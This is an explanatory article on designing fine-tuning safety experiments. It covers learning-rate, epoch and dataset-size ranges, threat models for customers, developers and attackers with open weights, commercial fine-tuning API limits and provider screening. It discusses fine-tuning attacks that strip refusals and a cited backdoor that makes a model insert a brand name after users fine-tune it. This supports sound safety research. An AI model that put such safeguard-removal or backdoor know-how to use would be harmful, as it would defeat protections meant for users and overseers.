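# Choosing realistic learning rates, epochs and dataset sizes for fine-tuning safety experiments

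## What a fine-tuning budget is and why an experiment's range should follow from one

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model, usually on a much smaller dataset and for a narrower purpose. A firm might fine-tune a model to answer support tickets in its house style. The training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model's safeguards also depend on these weights. Safeguards here are properties that developers build into a model to prevent harmful use, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests or a lack of knowledge about weapons. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a safeguard, deliberately or by accident, and researchers run experiments to find out how easily this happens.

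A fine-tuning safety experiment has to test some range of training settings, and the choice matters because a safeguard that survives 100 weight updates may be gone after 3,000. The range should come from the budget of the person whose fine-tuning the experiment represents. That budget consists of the settings they are allowed to change and the data, computing time and money available to them.

### The quantities in a training run

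Training adjusts a model's weights through many small updates, called optimizer steps. For each step, the training program takes a handful of examples, called a batch, and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text it should produce. It then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight were moved slightly on its own, and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. It usually follows a schedule, rising to a peak during a short warmup and then decaying. If a paper reports a single learning rate for such a run, it is normally the peak.

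An epoch is one full pass through the training dataset. The number of optimizer steps follows from three other numbers:

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

For example, *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) trained on 9,000 examples for three epochs at a batch size of eight, which comes to 9,000 × 3 / 8 = 3,375 steps. At a batch size of 64, the same three epochs would take about 422 steps.

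A step count alone doesn't fully describe a training run. One pass over 27,000 examples also takes 3,375 steps, but it is different training. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with half as many passes over 10,000. Loss on held-out text fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Their four datasets, which came from customers of the AI infrastructure company Baseten, also differed by a factor of about 20 in training tokens (word fragments) per example, so "5,000 examples" can describe very different amounts of training.

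The remaining choice is which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to each original weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, which sets how small the added matrices are, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072, under 1% of that. LoRA still performs nearly as well on ordinary tasks. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, LoRA at rank 64 achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss.

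### Why a bare learning rate does not transfer

The effect of a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ differs between experiments for several separate reasons, although papers often report learning rates as though they were directly comparable.

The effect of a learning rate depends partly on the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so a gradient of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0001 move a weight by one ten-millionth. Adam, whose AdamW variant is the standard choice for language models, first divides the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so it moves the same weight by roughly 0.0001, a thousand times as far. O'Neill and colleagues compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit, and found that Muon's best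 learning rate was about a third of AdamW's. Above that rate, Muon's loss rose quickly, while AdamW's stayed fairly flat.

Switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning makes a larger difference to the best learning rate. Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs a fine-tuning service, swept learning rates over 14 models in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) and found that the best LoRA rate was 9.8 times the best full fine-tuning rate. For runs shorter than about 100 steps, the company suggests a factor nearer 15, though it calls the evidence anecdotal. The proposed reason is that LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so early changes to its matrix $A$ have almost no effect and training begins slowly. O'Neill and colleagues report a ratio of about 33, with a best rate of $10^{-3}$ for LoRA and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning.

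The ratios of 10 and 33 probably conflict less than they appear to. The Baseten sweep tested rates spaced roughly threefold apart, so the two ratios differ by one step on its grid, and Baseten's researchers say their data only loosely constrain the multiplier. The absolute rates are harder to reconcile. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe prompts and found that the best rates were $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for LoRA and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning. The ratio is again ten, but the LoRA rate is one-twentieth of Baseten's. Both best rates were a quarter of those the researchers had fixed in advance, and using the higher rates lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for LoRA but only 0.2 for full fine-tuning.

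Even within LoRA, the best learning rate can depend on the adapter's rank and on how its update is scaled. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) predicts that, under one way of initialising the matrices and with a constant multiplier on the update $BA$, the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank $r$. Going from rank 16 to rank 256 would then divide the best rate by four. If the multiplier is $1/r$ instead, the predicted best rate doesn't depend on rank.

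People who switch their code to LoRA often keep their full fine-tuning learning rate, according to the *lora primer* in Thinking Machines' service documentation. That rate is too low for LoRA, so in a safety experiment it produces an undertrained model whose safeguards look stronger than they are.

The right learning rate also depends on batch size. If the batch grows fourfold and the dataset stays the same, the run has a quarter as many steps. Under SGD, each step then has to move the weights four times as far to cover the same total distance, so the learning rate should rise fourfold. Under Adam, it should only double, because the larger batch already doubles the useful part of each step. Averaging over four times as many examples halves the random noise in the gradient, and Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, which is mostly noise at small batches. *Batch size-invariance for policy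 optimization* (2021) gives both rules, linear for SGD and square-root for Adam, and *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives the Adam rule formally.

The square-root rule is unreliable for converting learning rates between fine-tuning setups, though. *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling* (2024) reports that Adam's best rate rises with batch size, peaks and then falls. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) cites language-model experiments that do fit the rule, for both AdamW and Muon. But under the rule, going from a batch size of 8 to 64 should raise the best rate about 2.8 times, and O'Neill and colleagues saw it shift by perhaps 1.6 times in the smaller Qwen models and not at all in Llama. An experimenter who changes the optimizer, tuning method or batch size is better off searching for the best rate again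 than converting the old one.

### One run and many runs

That search has its own budget, separate from the training budget. The training budget is what one fine-tuning run may use, in examples, tokens, steps or money. The search budget is the number of configurations an actor can try before keeping the best. An actor with a large training budget and no search budget gets one long run at a guessed learning rate, while one with a small training budget and a large search budget can try fifty short runs. The Baseten sweep planned 1,008 runs, or 28 for each pairing of a model with a dataset, which gives some idea of how many runs a company will plan when search is the main goal.

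Searching more settings can overturn a result even when the training budget stays the same. *Learning Rate Matters* revisits nine proposed improvements on LoRA whose reported gains often came from fixed or narrowly tuned settings. After wide searches over learning rate, batch size, rank and training length, it concludes that plain LoRA may suffice. Safety results have the same weakness. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated a published attack on a defended model five times, changing only the random order of the training examples. At two of the learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

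If a single run breaks a safeguard with probability 0.2, and runs are independent, then at least one of five succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, about 0.67, and at least one of twenty with probability 0.99. An actor who can repeat the run and keep the best model gets the maximum over random seeds, so the average applies only to an actor who gets one try.

### Three actors and what each controls

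A service customer fine-tunes a model that stays on a provider's computers. The customer supplies the data and chooses the settings the provider exposes, and the provider decides the rest. The provider can also screen the data, monitor how the customer uses the finished model and switch the model off. Some customers mean harm, but they face the same limits.

An ordinary developer fine-tunes a model for a legitimate task and does not want to damage its safeguards. When the weights are open, meaning that anyone can download them, the developer could use any training settings. In practice, they choose settings that work well for the task, often starting from a default or a published recipe. If they search for better settings, they do so to improve task performance, so any loss of safety is a side effect that they may never measure.

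According to Zloczower and colleagues, an attacker who has the model's weights controls the data, the training objective, the optimizer, the schedule and the number of updates. Moderation, monitoring and access controls no longer apply, and the attacker searches for harmfulness directly. The one real restraint is that the attacker needs the resulting model to be useful. An attack fails if the model stops refusing but also stops writing coherent text. Researchers build this into experiments as a capability constraint, a rule that counts an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability.

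Qi and colleagues similarly distinguish average-case safety, which concerns whether a typical user will remove a safeguard by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns whether any adversary can remove it on purpose. The developer falls under average-case safety, the attacker under worst-case security, and customers under either, depending on what they want. A threat model states who acts and with what access, aim and resources, and the range of settings to test follows from it.

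### What each kind of claim requires

Let $S$ be the set of settings an actor could use, including the choice of data. For each setting $s$ in $S$, let $H(s)$ be how harmful the fine-tuned model is and $C(s)$ how capable it remains. The claim "fine-tuning can break this safeguard" means that some $s$ in $S$ has $H(s)$ above a chosen threshold and, if the actor is an attacker, $C(s)$ above another, so one example is enough to prove it. The claim "this safeguard holds" means that no such $s$ exists in $S$, including the setting the actor would find after using the whole search budget.

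For the first claim, the risk is that the successful setting lies outside $S$. If refusals collapse only after training on 50,000 harmful examples, the result applies to an attacker who has them but not to a customer whose provider would reject the file. Successes with small budgets are the most informative. If refusals collapse after one epoch on 100 examples, the result applies to every actor who can do at least that much, because a larger budget always includes the smaller one.

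A claim that a safeguard holds depends on testing at the top of the range, with the most data, steps and attempts. Surviving 100 steps is almost no evidence that a safeguard would withstand an actor who can run 10,000. Too narrow a range here makes the safeguard look stronger than it is, whereas too wide a range in the first case exaggerates the danger to or from a weaker actor.

Learning rate does not fit this ordering from small budgets to large ones, because a high rate takes no more compute than a low one. If the rate is too low, the model barely changes, and if it is too high, the model breaks down. For example, when O'Neill and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA at $3 \times 10^{-3}$, all 16 runs ended no better on the task's text than the untouched model. The attacker's best rate lies between these extremes, so a sweep meant to support a "holds" claim has to extend far enough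 in both directions to show harmfulness rising and then falling among models that remain capable. If the most harmful model is at the edge of the grid, the sweep has not found the worst case.

Nobody can test every setting, so a "holds" claim always rests on a failure to find a counterexample. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a negative goal for this reason. The usual remedy is to state the budget as part of the claim. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 label certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. An attack outside the stated budget can still be worth knowing about, but Carlini and colleagues insist that it does not refute the claim.

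### The doubling test

Researchers studying adversarial examples were the first to face the question of how large a budget must be before a "holds" claim is credible. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image with changes too small to notice, that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The attacker finds it by making many small gradient-guided adjustments, and early papers often declared a defence robust after testing it with too few adjustments.

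Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against the number of iterations until the curve flattens, then doubling the iterations and checking that success does not rise. They note that few reasonable threat models describe an attacker who can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) makes the same point about time, arguing that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

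*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a case that shows both the value and the limit of the doubling test. A published defence had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 iterations and 10% with 250, and more iterations had no further effect. By the doubling test this attack had converged, but more searching still lowered accuracy. Running the attack three times per image brought it down to 7%, and repeating a different kind of attack a few times brought it to zero.

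Zloczower and colleagues apply the rule to fine-tuning, with optimizer steps in place of iterations. The case for it is arguably stronger there, because a company can patch a flaw in a hosted model but cannot recall copies of weights it has made public. The attacker chooses how long to train after seeing exactly what the developer released. By then the defence is fixed, while the attacker's budget can keep growing as computing gets cheaper or better methods appear.

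The analogy is not perfect. Fine-tuning steps on a large model cost money, so at some point it becomes reasonable to say that an attacker can afford 1,000 steps but not 10,000. Where that point lies depends on prices. More steps also don't always make an attack stronger. When O'Neill and colleagues took one model from two epochs to eight, its score on a test of general instruction-following dropped from 0.73 to 0.34, a loss that could leave the model unable to meet an attacker's capability constraint. A fair doubling test therefore keeps the best checkpoint along the way and tries doubling the number of distinct examples as well as the number of passes over them. Even then, the test can't be conclusive. Zloczower and colleagues concede that their own longest run is a finite budget, and that a defence which survived it might fail under a longer one.

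The other two actors eventually stop doubling. The ordinary developer stops when performance on the task stops improving, and a customer who has reached the provider's maximum number of epochs cannot double that number within the same run.

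## What commercial fine-tuning services let a customer set

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can set only what the provider's API accepts. To start a job, the customer uploads a file of examples, names a model and sends any chosen settings through the API. Providers publish the permitted values in their reference pages, and an experiment about such a customer is realistic only if it stays within them.

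For supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, the main settings in OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* are the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier, which scales a base learning rate that OpenAI sets. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*, which covers the OpenAI models hosted on Azure, has the same three settings and a random seed. IBM's *Parameters for tuning foundation models* describes watsonx.ai, where customers set the learning rate directly. E2E Networks, a smaller cloud company, also lets customers set the learning rate directly and offers more settings than the other three companies.

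| | OpenAI | Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | IBM (watsonx.ai) | E2E Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of documentation | November 2026 | June 2026 (settings), December 2025 (limits) | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Language models | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini (as of October 2025) | | |
| Methods | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | | |
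| Epochs | 1–50, default "auto" | Default "auto" | 1–50 | Adjustable |
| Batch size | 1–256, default "auto" | Default "auto" | 1–16, with 1–128 batches per update | Adjustable, with several batches per update |
| Learning rate | Multiplier above 0, no stated maximum, default "auto" | Multiplier, default "auto" | 0.00001–0.5 | Adjustable |
| Weights trained | | LoRA | | LoRA, with adjustable parameters |
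| Smallest dataset | 10 examples | | | |
| Longest example | 65,536 tokens | | | Adjustable |
| Largest dataset | | 1 GB across all files | | |
| Largest job | | 2 billion tokens, counting every epoch; 720 hours | | |
| Number of jobs | | 1 running, 20 queued, 100 in total | | |

A blank cell means that the table gives no value, which is different from there being no limit.

### How far the permitted ranges reach

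OpenAI's ranges allow very different amounts of training. With a file of 5,000 examples, a customer can run as few as 20 optimizer steps (one epoch at a batch size of 256) or as many as 250,000 (50 epochs at a batch size of one). Zloczower and colleagues, who were studying attackers with full access to the weights, trained for 3,375 steps, which is well within that range.

The maximum of 50 epochs applies only to a single job. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer can start a new job from a model that an earlier job produced, so two jobs can train a model for 100 epochs in total. The result probably differs somewhat from a single run of 100 epochs, since the learning-rate schedule presumably restarts with each job. OpenAI tests the model's safety after every job.

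A researcher can infer little about the amount of text from the minimum of ten examples. An example can contain up to 65,536 tokens, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, and OpenAI cuts off the end of anything longer. Ten examples could therefore total a few hundred tokens or as many as 655,360. Customers can also set a message's weight to zero, which stops the model from training on it. If a paper reports "100 examples" without a token count, the training budget could vary widely.

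Microsoft limits the size of a job more directly, by capping the number of tokens in the file multiplied by the number of epochs at two billion. With 50 epochs, the file can contain up to 40 million tokens. With only a few epochs, the file reaches the storage limit first. At roughly four bytes per token, one gigabyte holds 250 million tokens, which would take eight epochs to reach two billion. Published safety experiments are usually far smaller. If each of the 9,000 examples used by Zloczower and colleagues had 200 tokens, their three epochs would total 5.4 million tokens, about 0.3% of Microsoft's limit.

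The price of such a large job is modest for a company. Microsoft advertises fine-tuning on its own computing capacity from $1.70 per million input tokens. If it charges for every pass through the data, a job at the two-billion-token limit would cost at least $3,400.

Microsoft's limits do more to restrict how many runs a search can include. A customer can run one job at a time and 100 in total per resource (Azure's term for an instance of a service that a customer sets up). If each job took an hour, 100 jobs would take just over four days. A hundred jobs are enough to repeat Baseten's 28-run sweep for one model and one dataset three times, but far fewer than the 1,008 runs its researchers planned. The limit of five deployed fine-tuned models also slows testing, because the customer has to deploy a model before querying it. A customer with several resources could presumably run several searches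 at once.

### Preference and reinforcement fine-tuning

OpenAI and Microsoft also offer two other training methods, for which epochs and examples mean something slightly different. One of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It has an additional setting, beta, which controls the penalty for moving away from the original model and which OpenAI lets customers set above 0 and up to 2. A low beta lets the model move further for the same preferences, so a DPO safety experiment that leaves out beta omits one of the main controls on how much the model can change.

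In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which scores the model's answers. The grader can be a simple text comparison, a Python script or another language model. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model writes much of its own training text, so the size of the uploaded file is a poor guide to how much text the training involves. OpenAI also lets the customer set the model's reasoning effort, the frequency and size of evaluations during training, and a compute multiplier, which changes how much computing goes into exploring possible answers. Researchers using this method need to report the grader and the compute multiplier as well as the number of prompts.

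### What customers may choose and what they do choose

A service's documentation shows which settings are possible, which is enough to rule out some experiments. OpenAI does not allow 51 epochs in a single job, so a study that trains an open model for 51 epochs exceeds what one job on that service allows. But a setting's availability is very weak evidence that anyone uses it.

IBM, for example, allows learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to 0.5, a factor of 50,000. The range applies to all its tuning methods, which may explain its width. But a customer using LoRA at 0.5 would probably get a useless model, since that is more than 160 times the LoRA rate at which Baseten's Llama runs failed. IBM's minimum can also be too high. The best full fine-tuning rate in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, half that minimum.

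IBM's batch settings allow similarly unusual choices. A customer can put 16 examples in a batch and accumulate 128 batches before each update, for an effective batch size of 2,048. With a dataset of 2,000 examples, that would give at most one update per epoch. The reference page lists these settings but has no data on how many customers have tried this combination.

Defaults are closer to what customers actually use, because some customers never change them. OpenAI recommends leaving all three settings on "auto" for a first run, which lets it choose them based on the size of the dataset. But without usage data, nobody outside the company can tell how many customers follow this advice, how many then change a setting, or how large their datasets usually are.

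If a researcher compares 100 examples with 1,000 and leaves every setting on "auto", OpenAI may pick a different number of epochs, batch size or learning rate multiplier for the larger file, so any difference in safety could come from those settings. This is a fair simulation of a customer who accepts the defaults, but to measure the effect of the data alone, the researcher has to choose the settings explicitly.

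Reference pages can also be out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI's reference page still listed babbage-002, davinci-002 and GPT-3.5 Turbo as options for fine-tuning, although the company's *Deprecations* page gives scheduled shutdown dates of 28 September for the first two and 23 October for GPT-3.5 Turbo. To find out whether a setting is available, a researcher has to submit a job and see if the service accepts it.

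### The multiplier problem

A learning-rate multiplier $m$ gives an actual learning rate of

$$\eta = m\,\eta_0$$

where $\eta_0$ is the base rate. OpenAI lets the customer choose $m$ but does not give $\eta_0$ in its fine-tuning guides. A multiplier of 2 therefore has no known position on the learning-rate axis that researchers use for open models. If the base rate were $10^{-5}$, the actual rate would be $2 \times 10^{-5}$, one-fiftieth of Baseten's best LoRA rate. If it were $10^{-3}$, the actual rate would be twice Baseten's best and not far below the rate at which its Llama runs failed. The same multiplier could describe a run that barely changes the model or one that nearly destroys it.

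*Explore fine-tuning language models in Microsoft Foundry portal*, a training module about Microsoft's service, says that the learning rate multiplier is applied to the learning rate used in pretraining. Outside researchers can't calculate the resulting rate for OpenAI's recent models, because OpenAI has not published their pretraining rates. The module's description does suggest that the base rate differs between models. If so, a multiplier of 2 may give different learning rates on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and a researcher can't use a shared multiplier to compare how easily the two models lose their safeguards.

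The base learning rate may also have changed over time. The Microsoft module suggests trying multipliers from 0.02 to 0.2, but the example job in OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning guide, which uses GPT-4.1 nano, has a multiplier of 1, five to fifty times as high. That gap would be surprising if both numbers scaled the same kind of base rate, although this is only one example and a very small dataset might call for unusual settings. An experiment with a multiplier of 1 in a newer paper therefore didn't necessarily use ten times the learning rate of one with a multiplier of 0.1 in an older paper.

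Even a known base learning rate would be hard to interpret without knowing the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and whether the service uses LoRA or full fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* states that the company uses LoRA. OpenAI's guides do not name the method, the optimizer or the schedule.

### What a researcher can still report

Multipliers are still useful for comparing runs of one model on one service, because the unknown base cancels out of any ratio. As long as OpenAI keeps the base fixed, a multiplier of 4 gives eight times the learning rate of a multiplier of 0.5. To claim that a safeguard holds, a researcher needs to raise the multiplier until harmfulness peaks and the model begins to break down, which is possible without knowing the base. OpenAI's reference page lists no maximum that would cut this sweep short. The resulting claim applies to that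 model on that service, and the researcher can't convert it into a claim about a learning rate on an open model.

The researcher can also report the values that "auto" resolved to. In the example in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer names only a training file and a model, and the finished job's record lists ten epochs, a batch size of one, a multiplier of 1, 1,700 trained tokens and a random seed. These numbers are much more informative than "auto" and take no extra work to collect. The record's timestamps show that the job took about 15 minutes, which gives a rough idea of how quickly a customer could try different settings on a tiny file.

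Microsoft lets customers choose the seed and says that the same seed and settings should give the same result, except in rare cases. A researcher can therefore repeat a job with several seeds, as Qi and colleagues did on open models, and report both the spread of results and the most harmful one.

Progress during training is harder to observe. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, at the end of each epoch but keeps only the last three, so a 50-epoch job leaves copies from epochs 48, 49 and 50. If the model was most harmful after five epochs and then became incoherent, a researcher could not tell from those copies. Testing the model after one, two, four and eight epochs requires more than one job.

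Each checkpoint comes with its step number and can include the loss and accuracy on a validation file, a set of examples that the customer holds back from training. These figures partly make up for the missing learning rate. A researcher can measure how far a run lowered the validation loss, then look for the learning rate that lowers it by a similar amount on an open model. The two models differ before training and may respond differently to the same data, so a match in loss shows only that they learned the task to a similar degree, and their safeguards could still have changed by different amounts.

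### Screening of data and finished models

Providers can screen training files, so the available settings do not fully determine what a malicious customer can do. Such a customer can use only as many harmful examples as the provider would accept, which may be far below the maximum dataset size the service allows.

OpenAI also tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including violence, hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts, with a pass threshold for each. According to OpenAI, if too many test examples in a category fail, the company blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. It does not publish the thresholds in the guide.

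This check can distort research results. Researchers can only question models that OpenAI agrees to deploy, so the most harmful models may be missing from the data. If ten jobs produce four blocked models and six that answer few harmful questions, an average over the six would understate the effect of the training, but it would accurately reflect the harm a customer could get from the service. A paper can address both by also reporting how many jobs the provider blocked and in which categories.

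### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. It stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on 7 May 2026, and from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days on 2 July. OpenAI says the remaining customers will no longer be able to create jobs from 6 January 2027.

OpenAI originally told customers that they could keep using their fine-tuned models for as long as the base models remained available, but for most models that will not be long. It scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for removal on 23 October 2026. On 14 October, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on 14 January 2027, and their fine-tuned versions will shut down at the same time. A model trained on the last possible day will be available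 through the standard API for about a week. OpenAI mentions dedicated capacity as a way for some developers to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but they would have to arrange this with its sales team.

Once a base model is gone, nobody outside OpenAI can replicate a safety experiment on it by rerunning the fine-tuning job, try another seed, or ask the old fine-tuned model new questions. Outsiders will then be able to check published claims about GPT-4.1 only against the data the researchers saved. Anyone who still has access has until early January to collect more results. It would be wise to save the full answers, since better ways of scoring them may appear later.

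The customers these experiments represent have also changed. In 2025, an experiment on OpenAI's service could represent a stranger who opened an account and uploaded a file. Since May 2026, it can represent only an organisation that has fine-tuned there before, and since July only one that has also kept using a fine-tuned model. After 6 January, it will represent no current OpenAI customer. The results will then no longer be evidence of a risk from OpenAI's self-serve customers, but they will still be evidence of how fine-tuning can affect a large commercial model, and they may help other providers decide what to check.

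The closest surviving service is Microsoft's. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that it had added GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to its Global Training option, and that customers could host their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini regardless of where they had trained them. Microsoft's API reference still described the same three fine-tuning methods in June 2026, after OpenAI began closing its own platform. OpenAI's shutdown dates apply to its own API, so experiments on these models may remain relevant to Azure customers for longer. Azure's data checks, job limits and possibly its training software differ from OpenAI's, so a researcher would need to repeat an OpenAI experiment on Azure before applying its result there.

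### Services that give the customer more control

Several of the remaining services let customers set an actual learning rate. Microsoft lists the learning rate, batch size and epochs as adjustable on its managed compute, a separate option where the customer chooses the hardware, though some features are still in preview. E2E Networks lets customers set these three as well as the LoRA parameters, the maximum example length and the number of batches per update. A researcher can copy these settings directly into an experiment on open weights if the model and the other training details also match.

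Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, gives the customer much more control. The customer writes the training loop, the program that decides what happens at every step, and runs it on their own computer. That program sends batches to Tinker, which computes the gradients and updates the weights on its hardware. The customer can use a custom loss function, change the learning rate from one step to the next, reorder the data in response to earlier results and save a copy of the model at any point. Tinker has no epoch setting, because the customer's program controls how many times it goes through the data.

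For experiment design, a Tinker customer is more like an attacker who has the weights than like a customer of OpenAI's service. The main technical restriction is that Tinker offers only LoRA, not full fine-tuning. Since LoRA performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, this restriction may matter little for short attacks. Thinking Machines can still monitor its customers and close their accounts.

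These restrictions matter less when a model's weights are public. Tinker's models have open weights, so its rules mainly restrict customers who lack the hardware or skill to train the same model themselves, or who don't want to. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft releases the weights of GPT-4.1, so a customer who wants to fine-tune it cannot avoid a 50-epoch maximum or a rejected file by training the model elsewhere.

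## What ordinary developers do when they adapt a model

When a developer fine-tunes downloaded open weights, no provider caps the number of epochs or rejects the training file. The realistic range for these developers therefore has to come from what they choose to do, and there is little direct evidence of that. Library defaults and provider advice are easy to find, and some developers publish their settings. But nobody seems to have published a count of those settings or surveyed firms on how they fine-tune.

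### Library defaults

Many developers train with open-source libraries from Hugging Face, a company that also hosts models for download. Its Transformers library has a general training program called Trainer. The TRL library adapts Trainer to language models, and the PEFT library adds LoRA and similar methods.

According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, supervised fine-tuning in TRL defaults to three epochs, a batch size of eight examples per device (usually a GPU), and a peak learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ that falls linearly from the first step. Hugging Face's Trainer has the same defaults for epochs and batch size but a higher learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-5}$. An old version of the Trainer code has the same three values, as does SBERT's *Training Arguments*, which describes a library for models that turn sentences into vectors. The rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ is therefore probably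 a general starting point that wasn't chosen for current chat models.

With these defaults, the number of optimizer steps depends on the number of GPUs, because the batch size is set per GPU. Three epochs on Dolly, a public dataset of about 14,400 instructions with answers, take 5,400 steps on one GPU but 675 on eight, at the same learning rate. A paper that reports "default settings" therefore also needs to give the number of GPUs.

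Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of about $10^{-4}$ for LoRA, but its LoRA example code doesn't set one. A developer who copies the example therefore trains at the default of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is a fifth of the suggested rate and a fiftieth of Baseten's best LoRA rate. A realistic range for LoRA probably includes this mistaken rate, as long as the researcher doesn't present the undertrained model as typical of LoRA.

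Default settings are good evidence of what a developer's first run looks like. They are much weaker evidence about the model the developer eventually uses, particularly if the first run went badly. They also make developers look more uniform than they are, because they don't reflect developers who change a setting.

### Advice, model cards and surveys

After a first run, OpenAI advises customers to add one or two epochs if the model doesn't follow the training data closely enough, and to remove one or two if its answers have become too similar to each other. A customer who starts at three epochs would end up between one and five after one adjustment, far below the permitted 50. OpenAI also suggests raising the learning-rate multiplier if training isn't converging, but its guide has no matching advice about lowering it.

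OpenAI also expects a similar improvement from each doubling of the dataset. It suggests that customers estimate this gain by training once on all their data and once on half of it. In its guide, OpenAI treats fewer than 100 examples as relatively few but gives no typical dataset size. This advice is for getting good results on OpenAI's own models, so it doesn't describe what customers who ignore it do, or what developers who work with open weights do.

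Model cards, the description pages that accompany published models, are closer to a record of what developers do. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in the millions. Trainer can create a card when it uploads a model, often listing the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. A count of these values would be the best available evidence on ordinary practice, but the sample would be biased. Uploading is off by default, so the sample would exclude most private models and discarded runs. It would also include many tutorial exercises, and a single account could contribute thousands of near-identical models. Counting each account once, or weighting models by downloads, would reduce the distortion from tutorials and prolific accounts, but would not correct for the missing models.

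A survey could reach firms that publish nothing, but its respondents would probably describe projects that succeeded and might not remember the learning rate. The nearest substitute is the Baseten study, which used four datasets from real customers. O'Neill and colleagues chose the training settings and the number of examples themselves, so the study is evidence about the kind of data firms train on, but not about the settings or dataset sizes they use.

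### Imitating an ordinary developer

Gloaguen and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes a model that behaves normally until somebody fine-tunes it, then shows a hidden behaviour. Because the victim is an ordinary developer, the researchers chose settings close to Trainer's defaults: AdamW, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with a linear schedule, and a batch size of 32. They trained for 2,000 steps on sequences of 512 tokens, separately on four public datasets covering general instructions (Alpaca), programming (CodeAlpaca), mathematics (OpenMathInstruct) and medical questions (PubMedQA).

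The batch size of 32 matches the default of eight per device on four GPUs, but the step count is less obviously typical. At this batch size, 2,000 steps process 64,000 examples, which is about 1.3 epochs on a dataset the size of Alpaca (roughly 50,000 examples) and more than four on one the size of Dolly. The default three epochs would take about 4,700 steps on the Alpaca-sized dataset. Fixing the number of steps makes the four runs comparable, but developers who set the number of epochs instead would train for different numbers of steps on different datasets.

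The researchers also tested other settings, and changing just one could greatly change the result. In one version of the attack, fine-tuning causes Llama-3.2-1B to insert a brand name into its answers. After fine-tuning on PubMedQA at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the name appeared in 43.6% of answers on average over five runs. At $10^{-4}$ it appeared in 0.6%, and at $10^{-5}$ in 4.8%. Adding a warmup to the linear schedule reduced it to 18.8%. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as strongly robust to the user's choices, which seems too generous for the learning rate. TRL's default of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ falls between two tested values, $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$, that gave very different results.

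Copying one default tests only one setting, and a realistic experiment also needs to cover the settings around it. For full fine-tuning, the two Hugging Face defaults support testing at least the learning rates $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but they are little help in deciding how far beyond those values to go.

### What harmless training data does to safety

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) is the best-known early evidence that harmless data can weaken safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly made models answer harmful requests more often. Higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes generally did more damage.

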